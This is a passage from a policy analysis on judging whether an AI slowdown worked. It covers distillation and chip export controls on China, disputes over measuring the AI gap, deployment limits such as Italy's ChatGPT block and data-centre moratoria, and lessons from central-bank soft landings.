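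The main dispute is whether copying can lead to overtaking. Zhang's view suggests that China would slow down with the US. Interconnected expects China, like a hard-working student, to surpass the US eventually, whether or not it can keep learning from the US. If so, a US halt might slow China only for some months.

American companies began a partial test of these claims in 2026 when they tightened their defences. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block extraction. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, although the company expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning gives less protection in coding, where a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came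 from a campaign aimed at this kind of work.

If distillation is worth six months, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind over the next year or so, unless their developers find another source, as some are trying to do. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta. Chinese companies depend on the US as a whole but not on any one company, so they could still learn from Google's and Meta's models if only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

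### The chip controls as an attempt to slow one country

The US has been trying to slow Chinese AI since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the aim as denying China the best AI chips and crippling its ability to make substitutes. The first rules covered Nvidia's H100 chip. The government added the H800 a year later, and the fast memory that AI chips need in December 2024. The press had reported the memory plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei, China's leading chip designer, time to stockpile.

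Policy has changed direction since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule to control AI chip exports worldwide, but it was never enforced. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales to China of another advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, though Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it. An evaluator who treated the whole period since October 2022 as one constant policy would therefore be averaging the effects of several policies.

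The controls have probably held down China's supply of compute. According to 80,000 Hours, the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. But the gap in the compute that companies can use is only about 16-fold, because American chips still reach Chinese developers. Those chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

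Some of this trade is legal. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, sometimes replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. But enforcement can work. When Malaysia responded to a threat of US restrictions by requiring permits for chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

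Renting was the largest channel, and it needed no smuggling. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Customs figures for chips entering China would not have shown any of this work.

The US restricted chip renting in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of compute to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, at one site or across linked sites. The rule also covers chips already in place if their owner later rents them out in this way. Operators already serving such customers have until 17 February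 2027 to get permission.

The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. It has cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to an earlier report, and is looking for compute in Europe. Its rival Z.AI (Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

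The forecasts of these delays come from anonymous sources, and a late flagship model doesn't necessarily mean an equal loss of capability. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on a smaller existing model and which Z.AI says performs as well as models three or four times its size. GLM-5.5 was running late partly because of the new defences against distillation, so the rule on renting didn't cause all of the delay.

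The timing of releases may help to separate the two causes. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution predicts that the defences will first affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models. The limits on renting compute should mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. If the small updates arrive on time but the next generation is late, lost compute is the more likely cause.

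### Why analysts disagree about the gap

In 2026, analysts looking at much the same models found that China had caught up, was catching up, or was falling behind.

| Source and date | Finding |
|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, April | The best US model leads by 2.7%, so the gap has "effectively closed" |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Chinese open models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 |
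| Mozilla, September | Open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November | The gap may widen to nine months |

The Stanford figure in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* is a difference in scores rather than in time. A small difference in scores can represent months of work if the test is hard to improve on. The UK figures in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* concern models that anyone can download. Mozilla's figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also concern such models, but from every country. The November estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reflects both new American models and the tighter controls. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, against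 47 for the best Chinese model.

Measuring the gap in months can also mislead. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that analysts usually measure how long ago the frontier reached the follower's present level. Suppose Chinese models always trail by eight points on a capability index. The gap is about seven months if the frontier gains 14 points a year, and half that if it gains 28, so China would seem to be catching up when only the pace of American progress had changed.

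A slowdown would cause the opposite error. The gap is the time since the frontier reached China's current level, so if both countries stopped for six months, a seven-month gap would become a 13-month gap even though neither country had gained on the other. During a slowdown, evaluators should therefore also report the gap in index points and compare each country with its own forecast.

Even if people agreed on the size of the gap between American and Chinese models, they could still disagree about whether the chip controls worked. Critics can point to Chinese models that are only months behind as evidence that the controls failed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that the controls had failed after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, but he has an obvious interest in selling more chips. Supporters can reply that China would be level or ahead without the controls. Anthropic wants tighter controls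 and a crackdown on distillation to secure a commanding American lead, and it too would benefit from weaker competitors.

Differences in funding make the counterfactual harder to estimate. In congressional testimony, Chan attributed the shortage of compute at Chinese companies to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If that 4.5-fold difference were typical and unrelated to the controls, the controls would explain only the remaining factor of about 3.6 in the 16-fold compute gap. At 3.25 months per doubling, that factor corresponds to about six months. This estimate is very rough, partly because Chinese companies might have invested more if they could have bought the chips they wanted.

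The result may also change with time. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) points out that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems could sustain long training runs. If they can, the controls may have slowed China for a few years but made it harder to slow afterwards.

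The controls have most likely slowed Chinese AI, though by how much is still uncertain. They have not noticeably slowed the frontier, because American companies set it. They could help a slowdown indirectly, by lengthening the American lead and so giving US companies more time to slow down before a rival passes them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without an agreed figure, governments can always postpone a slowdown until the lead is larger.

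### What access an evaluator needs

To rule out that work moved from one company to another, an evaluator needs scores and training dates for internal models at every company near the frontier, including those outside the agreement. The evaluator also needs to know what each restricted company is using its chips for. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capability research, as Choussat and Khoja suggest. They would also need to question staff, because a job's purpose may not be clear from its label, and to see contracts with outside firms that might be doing the work instead.

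Finding undeclared compute is mostly accounting. Suppose chipmakers have delivered a million advanced chips, companies declare 930,000, and records show another 40,000 are broken or in storage. The remaining 30,000 are only 3%, but they are about 40 times the amount that triggers the new US rule on renting. An evaluator would have to trace them before ruling out a secret project. This requires sales records from chipmakers and resellers, and the right to visit data centres and check the chips' serial numbers.

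The evaluator must also know who is using the declared chips. The November rule may produce some of this information. It covers customers who train models on behalf of restricted companies, and US firms exempt from licensing in five high-risk countries must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But the threshold applies to one site or a group of linked sites, so a company could spread smaller jobs across unconnected sites. An evaluator would need to add up each customer's use across all sites.

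Checking China without its consent is harder, but evaluators can still test the best models from most leading Chinese companies, because anyone can download them. These tests don't reveal the companies' internal models or job records. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute on their own. It also proposes a fully verifiable data centre, which might eventually let rival governments check each other's work without inspectors reading everything.

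An evaluator cannot find every small project, however much access it has. It should therefore publish the largest amount of compute that its checks could have missed, and estimate how far a company could have advanced with it. If that advance could cancel most of the measured delay, the evaluator has not yet ruled out that the work moved elsewhere.

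## Judging limits on deployment

Judging a limit on deployment requires measuring how much AI people use, which capability scores don't show. Capability depends on the single best model, so one unrestricted company can undo an attempt to slow it, whereas use is a total across millions of people and many models, most of them well short of the frontier. That total can keep growing for years after the best models stop improving, as businesses find new uses for the models they already have.

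### Release dates, users and volume

Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect. An evaluator should record the day each group of customers got access, since companies sometimes release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. If a rule delays only releases, the gap between internal and public models should grow by the length of the delay. If releases come later but the gap stays the same, research has slowed instead. The same check works for voluntary measures, such as Anthropic's hold on releases.

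Delaying a release doesn't necessarily reduce use. In December 2025, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* relayed a report that improvements to OpenAI's models no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, because the models already handled ordinary questions well. Holding back a new model would hardly change how those people use ChatGPT, though it could matter a lot to programmers.

The number of users is a better measure, but it doesn't measure how much each person uses AI. Volume is the number of users multiplied by average use. If a rule drives away 20% of users and the rest double their use, volume rises by 60%. This could easily happen now that one programmer can keep a team of AI agents running all day. Companies can report volume in tokens, although a model that reasons at length uses more tokens for the same job. Revenue is easier for outsiders to find, but a price cut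 can lower it while use is growing.

### What the surveys measure

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share using it at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, and at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. Fortune reported that the overall share had reached a quarter by December 2026 and was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

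Surveys of workers give quite different numbers depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. A limit that turned daily users into occasional ones would greatly reduce use without changing the 53%.

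Large firms also count for more in adoption figures based on workers than in those based on firms. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers, including people who did not use AI themselves.

The wording of the question matters just as much. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. In November it began asking about the use of AI in any business function. A restaurant that used AI only to write its advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. TechInformed reports that the change almost doubled measured use. If a limit on AI had begun that month, critics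 could have cited official statistics to argue that AI use had almost doubled under it.

When a statistical agency changes a survey question, it can ask half its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few months. An evaluator can then convert one series into the other.

The same survey asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which gives an evaluator a forecast made before the policy. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to, and actual use was in line with that by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The forecasts are not always this accurate. TechInformed notes that use at first fell short of firms' expectations and then exceeded them for a time.

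### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, which took effect the next day. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and it opened an investigation. Italians regained access on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The authority wanted to protect privacy, not slow AI, but the block gave economists a rare chance to study what happens when a popular AI product suddenly becomes unavailable in one country.

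Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in Italians' activity after the block with the change in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was whether a programmer released a finished version of some software on a given day. Programmers who listed an employer or other organisation normally released one on about 2.4% of days. That rate fell by about half on the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

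That result attracted attention, but the evidence for it was weak. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in each of two groups, programmers who listed an organisation and those who didn't. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck would be about a third.

Kreitmeir and Raschky reached different results in their revision, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which enlarged the sample to over 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison. They looked at Monday to Thursday before the block and the same four days after it, stopping before the Easter holiday. Italians were no less likely overall to produce something on a given day. Less experienced programmers, defined as those who opened accounts in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely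 to do so in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, although they resolved fewer reported problems.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 gave beginners code with errors they couldn't spot, though they allow that it may instead have distracted them. Their main finding changed in 14 months from a halving of output to no overall effect. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of Italy's block on ChatGPT, estimated that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. The three estimates use different measures and samples, so anyone who chose a measure after seeing the results could have defended almost any conclusion.

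Many Italians also tried to evade the block. The simplest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared VPN searches in Italy with those in a synthetic Italy built from other EU countries. On the first working day, Italian searches were 52 points higher on a 100-point index, and the difference faded over the next three days. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by roughly a tenth that week. *Beyond Code* found that VPN searches returned to normal when the block ended.

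Evasion makes a ban's measured effect smaller than the effect of losing access. If a fifth of programmers got around the block and lost nothing, a measured fall of 8.7% across everyone would mean a fall of 8.7 / 0.8, or about 11%, among those who complied. Nobody knows the actual fraction. Searches for ways around the block don't show how many people succeeded, and Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers. Programmers could also legally switch to other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, which used OpenAI's technology and remained available.

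Investors seem to have taken the block more seriously than programmers did. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less during the block than shares of less exposed ones. Lost work can hardly explain a difference that large, because a company that lost a tenth of its output for the whole month would lose less than 1% of its annual output. If the estimate is right, investors were probably worried about stricter regulation in the years ahead.

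A four-week block can show how quickly people look for a way around a ban and how much disruption it causes in the first few days, but not what a lasting ban would do. People who expect a tool to return within weeks can put off the work that needs it, and few businesses will retrain staff or redesign a product in that time. Over several years, businesses might do both or move the work abroad. The studies also measured programmers' output, not how much AI Italians used. To find out whether the block reduced use, an evaluator would have needed usage records from OpenAI and its competitors.

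### Singapore's moratorium and the boom in Johor

Governments can also limit AI use by limiting the data centres that run it. Most data-centre moratoria so far are about electricity, water and land, and they restrict training as well as use. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, before the AI boom, while it looked for a way to reconcile their growth with its climate commitments. Gan Kim Yong (2022), then the trade minister, told parliament in *Written reply to PQ on data centres* that the country had more than 70 data centres in 2021, with about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity.

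The moratorium didn't affect projects that had already been approved, so construction continued. JLL, a property consultancy, notes that Google opened its third Singapore data centre in August 2022 and that other large sites were finished that year, three years after approvals stopped.

The shortage of new sites also outlasted the moratorium. Koh (2026), in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*, reports that the government invited applications again in July 2022 and a year later awarded 80 MW to four operators. One of them, Equinix, did not expect to open its data centre until the end of 2026. In August 2026 the government awarded another 200 MW, on condition that at least half the power came from green sources. It has therefore awarded only 280 MW since 2019, or 28% of Singapore's capacity in 2021.

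Meanwhile, data centres multiplied in Johor, the Malaysian state connected to Singapore by a one-kilometre causeway. DC Byte (2024), a market research firm, put Johor's total capacity above 1,500 MW in February 2024. Most of it had been added in three years, and DC Byte attributed much of the growth to Singapore's moratorium. Mallesons' *Can the data centre goldrush go green* puts the state's capacity four years earlier at 10 MW.

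The comparison exaggerates the boom, because the 10 MW was already running while the later total includes sites that were only planned. The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite* reports that all of Malaysia's data centres drew 850 MW in 2025, only 55% of what the authorities had approved. That is still a lot of new capacity compared with Singapore's total of about 1,000 MW in 2021. If Singapore would have added 500 MW by 2025 without the moratorium, Malaysia's growth has more than replaced it.

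Singapore's moratorium caused only part of Johor's growth. Malaysia had cheaper land and power, and demand for AI was rising everywhere, so developers would have built some of these sites anyway. Johor also can't replace every site in Singapore, because some customers need their data processed close by. The moratorium most likely caused a temporary shortage in the region, until Johor could build enough to relieve it. An evaluator who looked only at Singapore would have mistaken this for a lasting slowdown.

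The neighbour may eventually impose limits too. Johor now refuses the most water-intensive kinds of data centre, and residents have protested against one complex, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

### Dublin's growth under a moratorium

Shortly before Christmas 2021, Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, began telling companies that it would not connect new data centres in the Dublin area until at least 2028, as RTÉ reported in *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, publishes the electricity use of data centres nationwide. These figures are a good guide to Dublin, since 97% of the country's data centres are there, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision 3* (2026).

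| Year | Electricity used by Irish data centres (GWh) | Increase on previous year (GWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 32% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 31% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 10% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 10% |

Irish data centres used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, which was possible because EirGrid had already signed contracts for far more power than they were using. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts the contracted total at 2,000 MW, mostly around Dublin. The 7,663 GWh used in 2025 averages about 875 MW, less than half the contracted total. The CRU, which regulates Irish utilities, cites a forecast that contracted projects alone will keep demand growing until 2034.

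Growth in data centres' electricity use slowed after 2022. If they had kept adding 1,261 GWh a year, they would have used about 9,056 GWh in 2025, so actual use was 15% lower. The moratorium is a doubtful explanation, since the industry as a whole still had plenty of contracted power to grow into. It may have had some effect, though, because some companies without contracts may have been shut out and sites rarely draw their full allowance. Little of the work seems to have moved to other parts of Ireland, since almost all the data centres are still in Dublin, but some may have gone abroad.

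The moratorium failed if the goal was to reduce electricity use, but it may have succeeded if the goal was only to prevent new commitments on the grid. The CRU effectively ended it in December 2025 with rules that require new data centres to provide their own generation or storage, but EirGrid still considers greater Dublin full.

### American moratoria

In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to ban new data centres for a year, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium that December. His March 2026 bill would stop construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical one in June, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent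 Regulation*. Unlike most local measures, the two bills are explicitly about AI. Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, objected that developers would build almost the same capacity elsewhere, which would weaken the US.

On 14 July 2026, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centres. For up to a year, the state will issue no discretionary permits for those that use 50 MW or more, unless it had already deemed the application complete. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that more than 12,000 MW of very large users, including data centres, were waiting to connect to the grid in May. That figure overstates how much the moratorium blocks, because some of those users aren't data centres, some fall under the threshold and some may never have been built. A developer could also stay under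 the threshold by splitting a large project into several 49 MW sites. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter bill, with a 20 MW threshold, was on its way to the governor in December.

Local measures have spread much faster. Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* counted nearly 500 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban through September 2026, though some had already expired. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium after two weeks when a developer sued for $100 million.

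Many of these measures stop very little. Pima County in Arizona exempted the two projects that residents had complained about, and Guilford County in North Carolina scheduled a hearing on a moratorium when it had no applications to block, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026). Denver's moratorium came too late to stop a data centre already under construction, but it has delayed two more buildings on the same site.

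Estimates of the total effect differ widely. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) cites Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition and counted 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* says the bans have delayed three projects totalling 2,300 MW. The sources probably count different things, since towns can stop a project without a moratorium. New Brunswick, New Jersey, did so by removing data centres from the permitted uses of one site. That project was tiny by industry standards, which is a reason to count megawatts instead of projects.

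The United States expects to add 38,000 MW in 2027, so 2,300 MW is about 6% of a year's construction, or three weeks' worth. This probably overstates the lost capacity, because developers can build elsewhere and many projects run late without any ban. JLL found that 57% of projects worldwide were at least three months late in 2025, partly because of grid connections and equipment. A review for Colorado Springs found almost no national data on what different local rules achieve, according to The Insider's *После выборов регулирование дата-центров в США стало политикой штатов*.

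A large state could have much more effect than hundreds of towns. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship in November 2026, has promised to halt new approvals of data centres until the state has rules to protect residents. Texas is one of the fastest-growing markets for them, so researchers should start recording its permits and those of neighbouring states now.

### From announced limits to actual use

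An evaluator can estimate the effect of a moratorium on data centre permits by starting with all the capacity it appears to block and subtracting what it doesn't delay. Suppose a state has 1,000 MW of planned data centres and stops issuing permits for a year. If 400 MW already have permits, the moratorium affects only 600 MW. If developers quickly build 450 MW of that in other states, 150 MW remains. If half of the remainder would have been a year late anyway because of grid constraints, the moratorium has delayed only 75 MW.

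For a limit on access, the evaluator should count how many people evade it and how many switch to another AI product. Italy's data protection authority could have cut ChatGPT use to almost nothing while Italians used AI nearly as much as before. Usage figures should therefore cover all the main AI products and include estimates of traffic through VPNs.

The evaluator also needs to know whether use fell or only grew more slowly. A slower rise in the share of users is weak evidence that a policy worked, because adoption usually slows as fewer potential users remain. Among computing and publishing firms, over 60% already use AI, so that share can't double, although the amount each firm uses AI still could. Volume and intensity of use therefore become more informative as the share of users levels off.

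A limit on use can speed up research. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research, and a rule cuts customers' use by a third. That frees 20% of the company's chips, and if it moves them all to research, its research compute rises by half. Lower revenue would eventually leave it with less money for new chips, but until then a policy that succeeded in slowing deployment could speed up the development of more capable models.

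## Checking whether the slowdown caused a sharp disruption

Once a judge knows how much a policy slowed AI, the next step is to find out whether the policy also caused a recession, a wave of defaults or the loss of services that people depend on.

The idea of a landing comes from central banking. A central bank raises interest rates to slow an economy when prices are rising too fast. Economists call the result a soft landing if inflation falls without a recession, and a hard landing if a serious recession follows. Brookings' *What is a soft landing?* notes that neither term has an official definition and that many economists still call it a soft landing if the recession is mild.

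People also disagree about what a soft landing should protect. At a 2022 lecture by the Princeton economist Alan Blinder (*Alan Blinder on Landings Hard and Soft*), the host, Markus Brunnermeier, asked whether to judge a landing by output and jobs, inflation, lending or asset prices. He also asked whether a landing could be soft for the United States but hard for poorer countries, if investors pulled their money out of those countries. An AI slowdown could similarly bankrupt the builders of data centres without harming American employment, or hurt the countries that make chips for the US without hurting the US itself.

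### The Federal Reserve's record

Blinder (2023), in *Landings, Soft and Hard*, studied 11 periods of rising interest rates and concluded that the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, had done better than the conventional view that it has achieved only one soft landing since 1965. The figures below come from the slides for his 2022 lecture, *Landings Hard and Soft*.

| Period of rising rates | Rise in the Fed's main rate (percentage points) | Recession began | Fall in GDP |
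|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–66 | 1.75 | None | None |
| 1967–69 | 5.4 | January 1970 | 0.6% |
| 1972–74 | 9.6 | December 1973 | 2.7% |
| 1977–80 | 13.0 | February 1980 | 2.2% |
| 1980–81 | 10.0 | August 1981 | 2.1% |
| 1983–84 | 3.15 | None | None |
| 1988–89 | 3.25 | August 1990 | 1.4% |
| 1993–95 | 3.1 | None | None |
| 1999–2000 | 1.9 | April 2001 | 0.1% |
| 2004–06 | 4.25 | January 2008 | 3.8% |
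| 2015–19 | 2.25 | March 2020 | 10.1% |

The Fed managed three soft landings if any recession makes a landing hard, and five if a fall in GDP of less than 1% still counts as soft. Brookings attributes the total of five to Blinder. But his criteria, as Brookings reports them, also count a landing as soft if no recession began for at least a year after the rate rises. Applied literally to the table, they give eight soft landings, because the recessions of 1990, 2008 and 2020 began 14 to 19 months after the rises ended. In his slides, Blinder called seven of the landings "pretty soft".

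He also pointed out that the Fed never intended a soft landing in 1972–74, 1977–80 or 1980–81. Without those three cases, the literal rule gives eight successes out of eight. The strictest rule, applied to all 11 cases, gives three successes, or 27%.

Much of the difference depends on how to treat bad luck. Blinder blames the 1990 recession on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and higher interest rates did not cause the pandemic that led to the 2020 recession. The 2008 recession is harder to classify. Blinder doubts that the Fed's rate rises caused it, partly because they had ended a year and a half earlier. That timing is weak evidence, since economists have long described the lags of interest-rate policy as "long and variable". *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (2013) reviewed 67 studies and found that prices took an average of 29 months to reach their lowest point after a rate rise, and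 between 25 and 50 months in developed economies. Output may respond sooner, but it would still have been premature to declare a soft landing in mid-2007.

Besides a threshold and a date, the test for an AI slowdown should specify which outside events would excuse a bad result. Otherwise, a government can blame almost any recession on something other than the slowdown.

### Volcker and the soft landing of 1994–95

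When Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed in August 1979, inflation was about 11%. The Fed raised interest rates sharply, and in the spring of 1980 government controls on credit caused a brief but severe slump. Volcker eased monetary policy while inflation was still in double digits, then tightened it again. By January 1981 the Fed's main rate was above 19%. A 16-month recession began that July, and unemployment reached 10.8%. Inflation had fallen to about 3% by mid-1983. Volcker achieved his aim, but the landing wasn't soft by any reasonable definition. Money and Banking's *Managing Disinflation* argues that easing too early had made reducing inflation more damaging to the economy.

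The Fed under Alan Greenspan raised its rate from 3% to 6% between early 1994 and early 1995, then made three small cuts when the economy weakened more than the Fed wanted. Growth slowed from 4.4% in 1994 to an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 1995, without a recession. Inflation stayed around 3%. Blinder, the Fed's vice chairman at the time, calls this the perfect soft landing.

Greenspan had a much easier task than Volcker. Inflation was only 2.8% when Greenspan began, and he was trying to stop it from rising, whereas Volcker had to bring it down by about eight points. A limit on AI that takes effect before progress accelerates would resemble Greenspan's policy. Halving the pace after companies have ordered chips and borrowed money expecting rapid progress would be closer to Volcker's.

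### The sacrifice ratio

Economists use the sacrifice ratio to measure how much output is lost for each percentage point that inflation falls. Suppose a central bank cuts inflation from 8% to 4%, and output is 2% below its normal path in the first year, 3% below in the second and 1% below in the third. The total loss is 6% of a year's output, so the sacrifice ratio is 6/4, or 1.5.

*What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?* (Ball, 1994) repeats a calculation of this kind by the economist Gregory Mankiw for Volcker's policy. Between 1982 and 1985, the yearly amounts by which unemployment exceeded its normal level added up to 9.5 percentage points. Each point of extra unemployment goes with roughly two points of lost output, so the total loss was about 19% of a year's output. Inflation fell by 6.7 points, so the sacrifice ratio is 19/6.7, or 2.8.

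Ball's own estimate for the same episode is only 1.8. He draws a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) from output when inflation peaks to output a year after inflation reaches its low point, and adds up the shortfall below the line. The choice of normal path therefore matters as much here as the choice of forecast does for AI progress. Cecchetti and Rich estimated the cost of reducing inflation with three statistical models and found the results so imprecise that they called them a very unreliable guide.

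Ball compared 28 episodes in nine countries and found that lowering inflation quickly led to less lost output than lowering it slowly. One explanation is that people change the wages and prices they expect when they see that a central bank is serious. This is a reason not to assume that a gradual policy is always gentler. But it probably applies less well to AI, because an announcement can change what investors expect, but the owner of a half-built data centre still has to repay the loan on it.

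A similar ratio, lost output divided by months of delay, could be used to compare AI policies. If a policy leaves GDP 0.5% below forecast for two years, the total loss is 1% of a year's output. If it delays AI by six months, the loss is about 0.17% of a year's output per month of delay. For a policy that reduces output by 0.1% of a year's total and delays AI by three months, the ratio is much lower, about 0.03%. These ratios would be rough because lost output and delay are both uncertain. The estimates of Anthropic's pace without a policy implied a delay of anywhere from 1.1 to 7.7 months, which alone would change the ratio by a factor of seven.

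### The disputed landing after 2022

US inflation reached 7.2% in June 2022 on the Fed's preferred measure, and the Fed raised its main rate by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023. Many economists expected a recession. The Sling's *The Federal Reserve Isn’t Responsible for the Soft Landing* reports that Bloomberg Economics put the probability of a recession at 100%. Money and Banking had found 17 large falls in inflation in four countries since the 1950s, all accompanied by recessions, and doubted that the Fed could avoid a mild one.

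Inflation fell by about five percentage points without a recession, and unemployment stayed below 4% through the worst of the rate rises. A Fed staff paper from November 2022, *How Large is the Output Cost of Disinflation?*, had simulated a fall in inflation in 40 economic models and found sacrifice ratios that were high by historical standards. NBER's *Post-Pandemic Disinflation in the Historical Context* found that the actual median across 24 advanced economies was close to zero, the lowest on record. But the ratio omits the cost of the high inflation itself. Central banks had started late, and inflation during these years was typically about four percentage points above 2%.

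Whether the Fed deserves the credit is still in dispute. The San Francisco Fed's *Does Monetary Policy Tightening Reduce Inflation?* (2025) estimates that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, would have averaged about three percentage points higher between 2022 and 2024 without the rate rises. It measured how inflation had responded to 35 past unexpected rate rises and applied the result to these increases.

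*Disinflation Explanation* (2023), from the Biden White House's Council of Economic Advisers, instead attributed more than 80% of the fall in core inflation to recovering supply chains, alone or together with the state of the labour market. Dao, Mishra and Leigh's *Inflation's Rise and Fall* (2024) likewise traced most of the rise and fall across 21 economies to energy and supply shocks. Brookings' *COVID-19 inflation was a supply shock* went further, suggesting that the rate rises may have done little to lower inflation.

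These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The Council divided the actual fall in inflation among its causes, and because unemployment had hardly changed, its model attributed little of the fall to the labour market on its own. But without higher rates, unemployment might have fallen further and pushed inflation up. A policy that cancels out a new source of inflation doesn't show up in such a calculation, just as a limit on AI that cancels out an acceleration produces a straight line on a chart. The San Francisco Fed estimated what would have happened without the rate rises, which is more useful, but its estimate depends on scaling up the effects of small, unexpected rate changes to a very large increase that markets mostly expected.

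The New York Fed (2024) gives an intermediate explanation. When imported parts and workers were both scarce, firms couldn't replace one with the other, which made inflation worse. As both shortages eased, this effect reversed. In its model, inflation fell by 2.2 points over ten quarters, compared with 1.8 if the shortages had come and gone separately. The Fed's policy and good luck probably both helped lower inflation.

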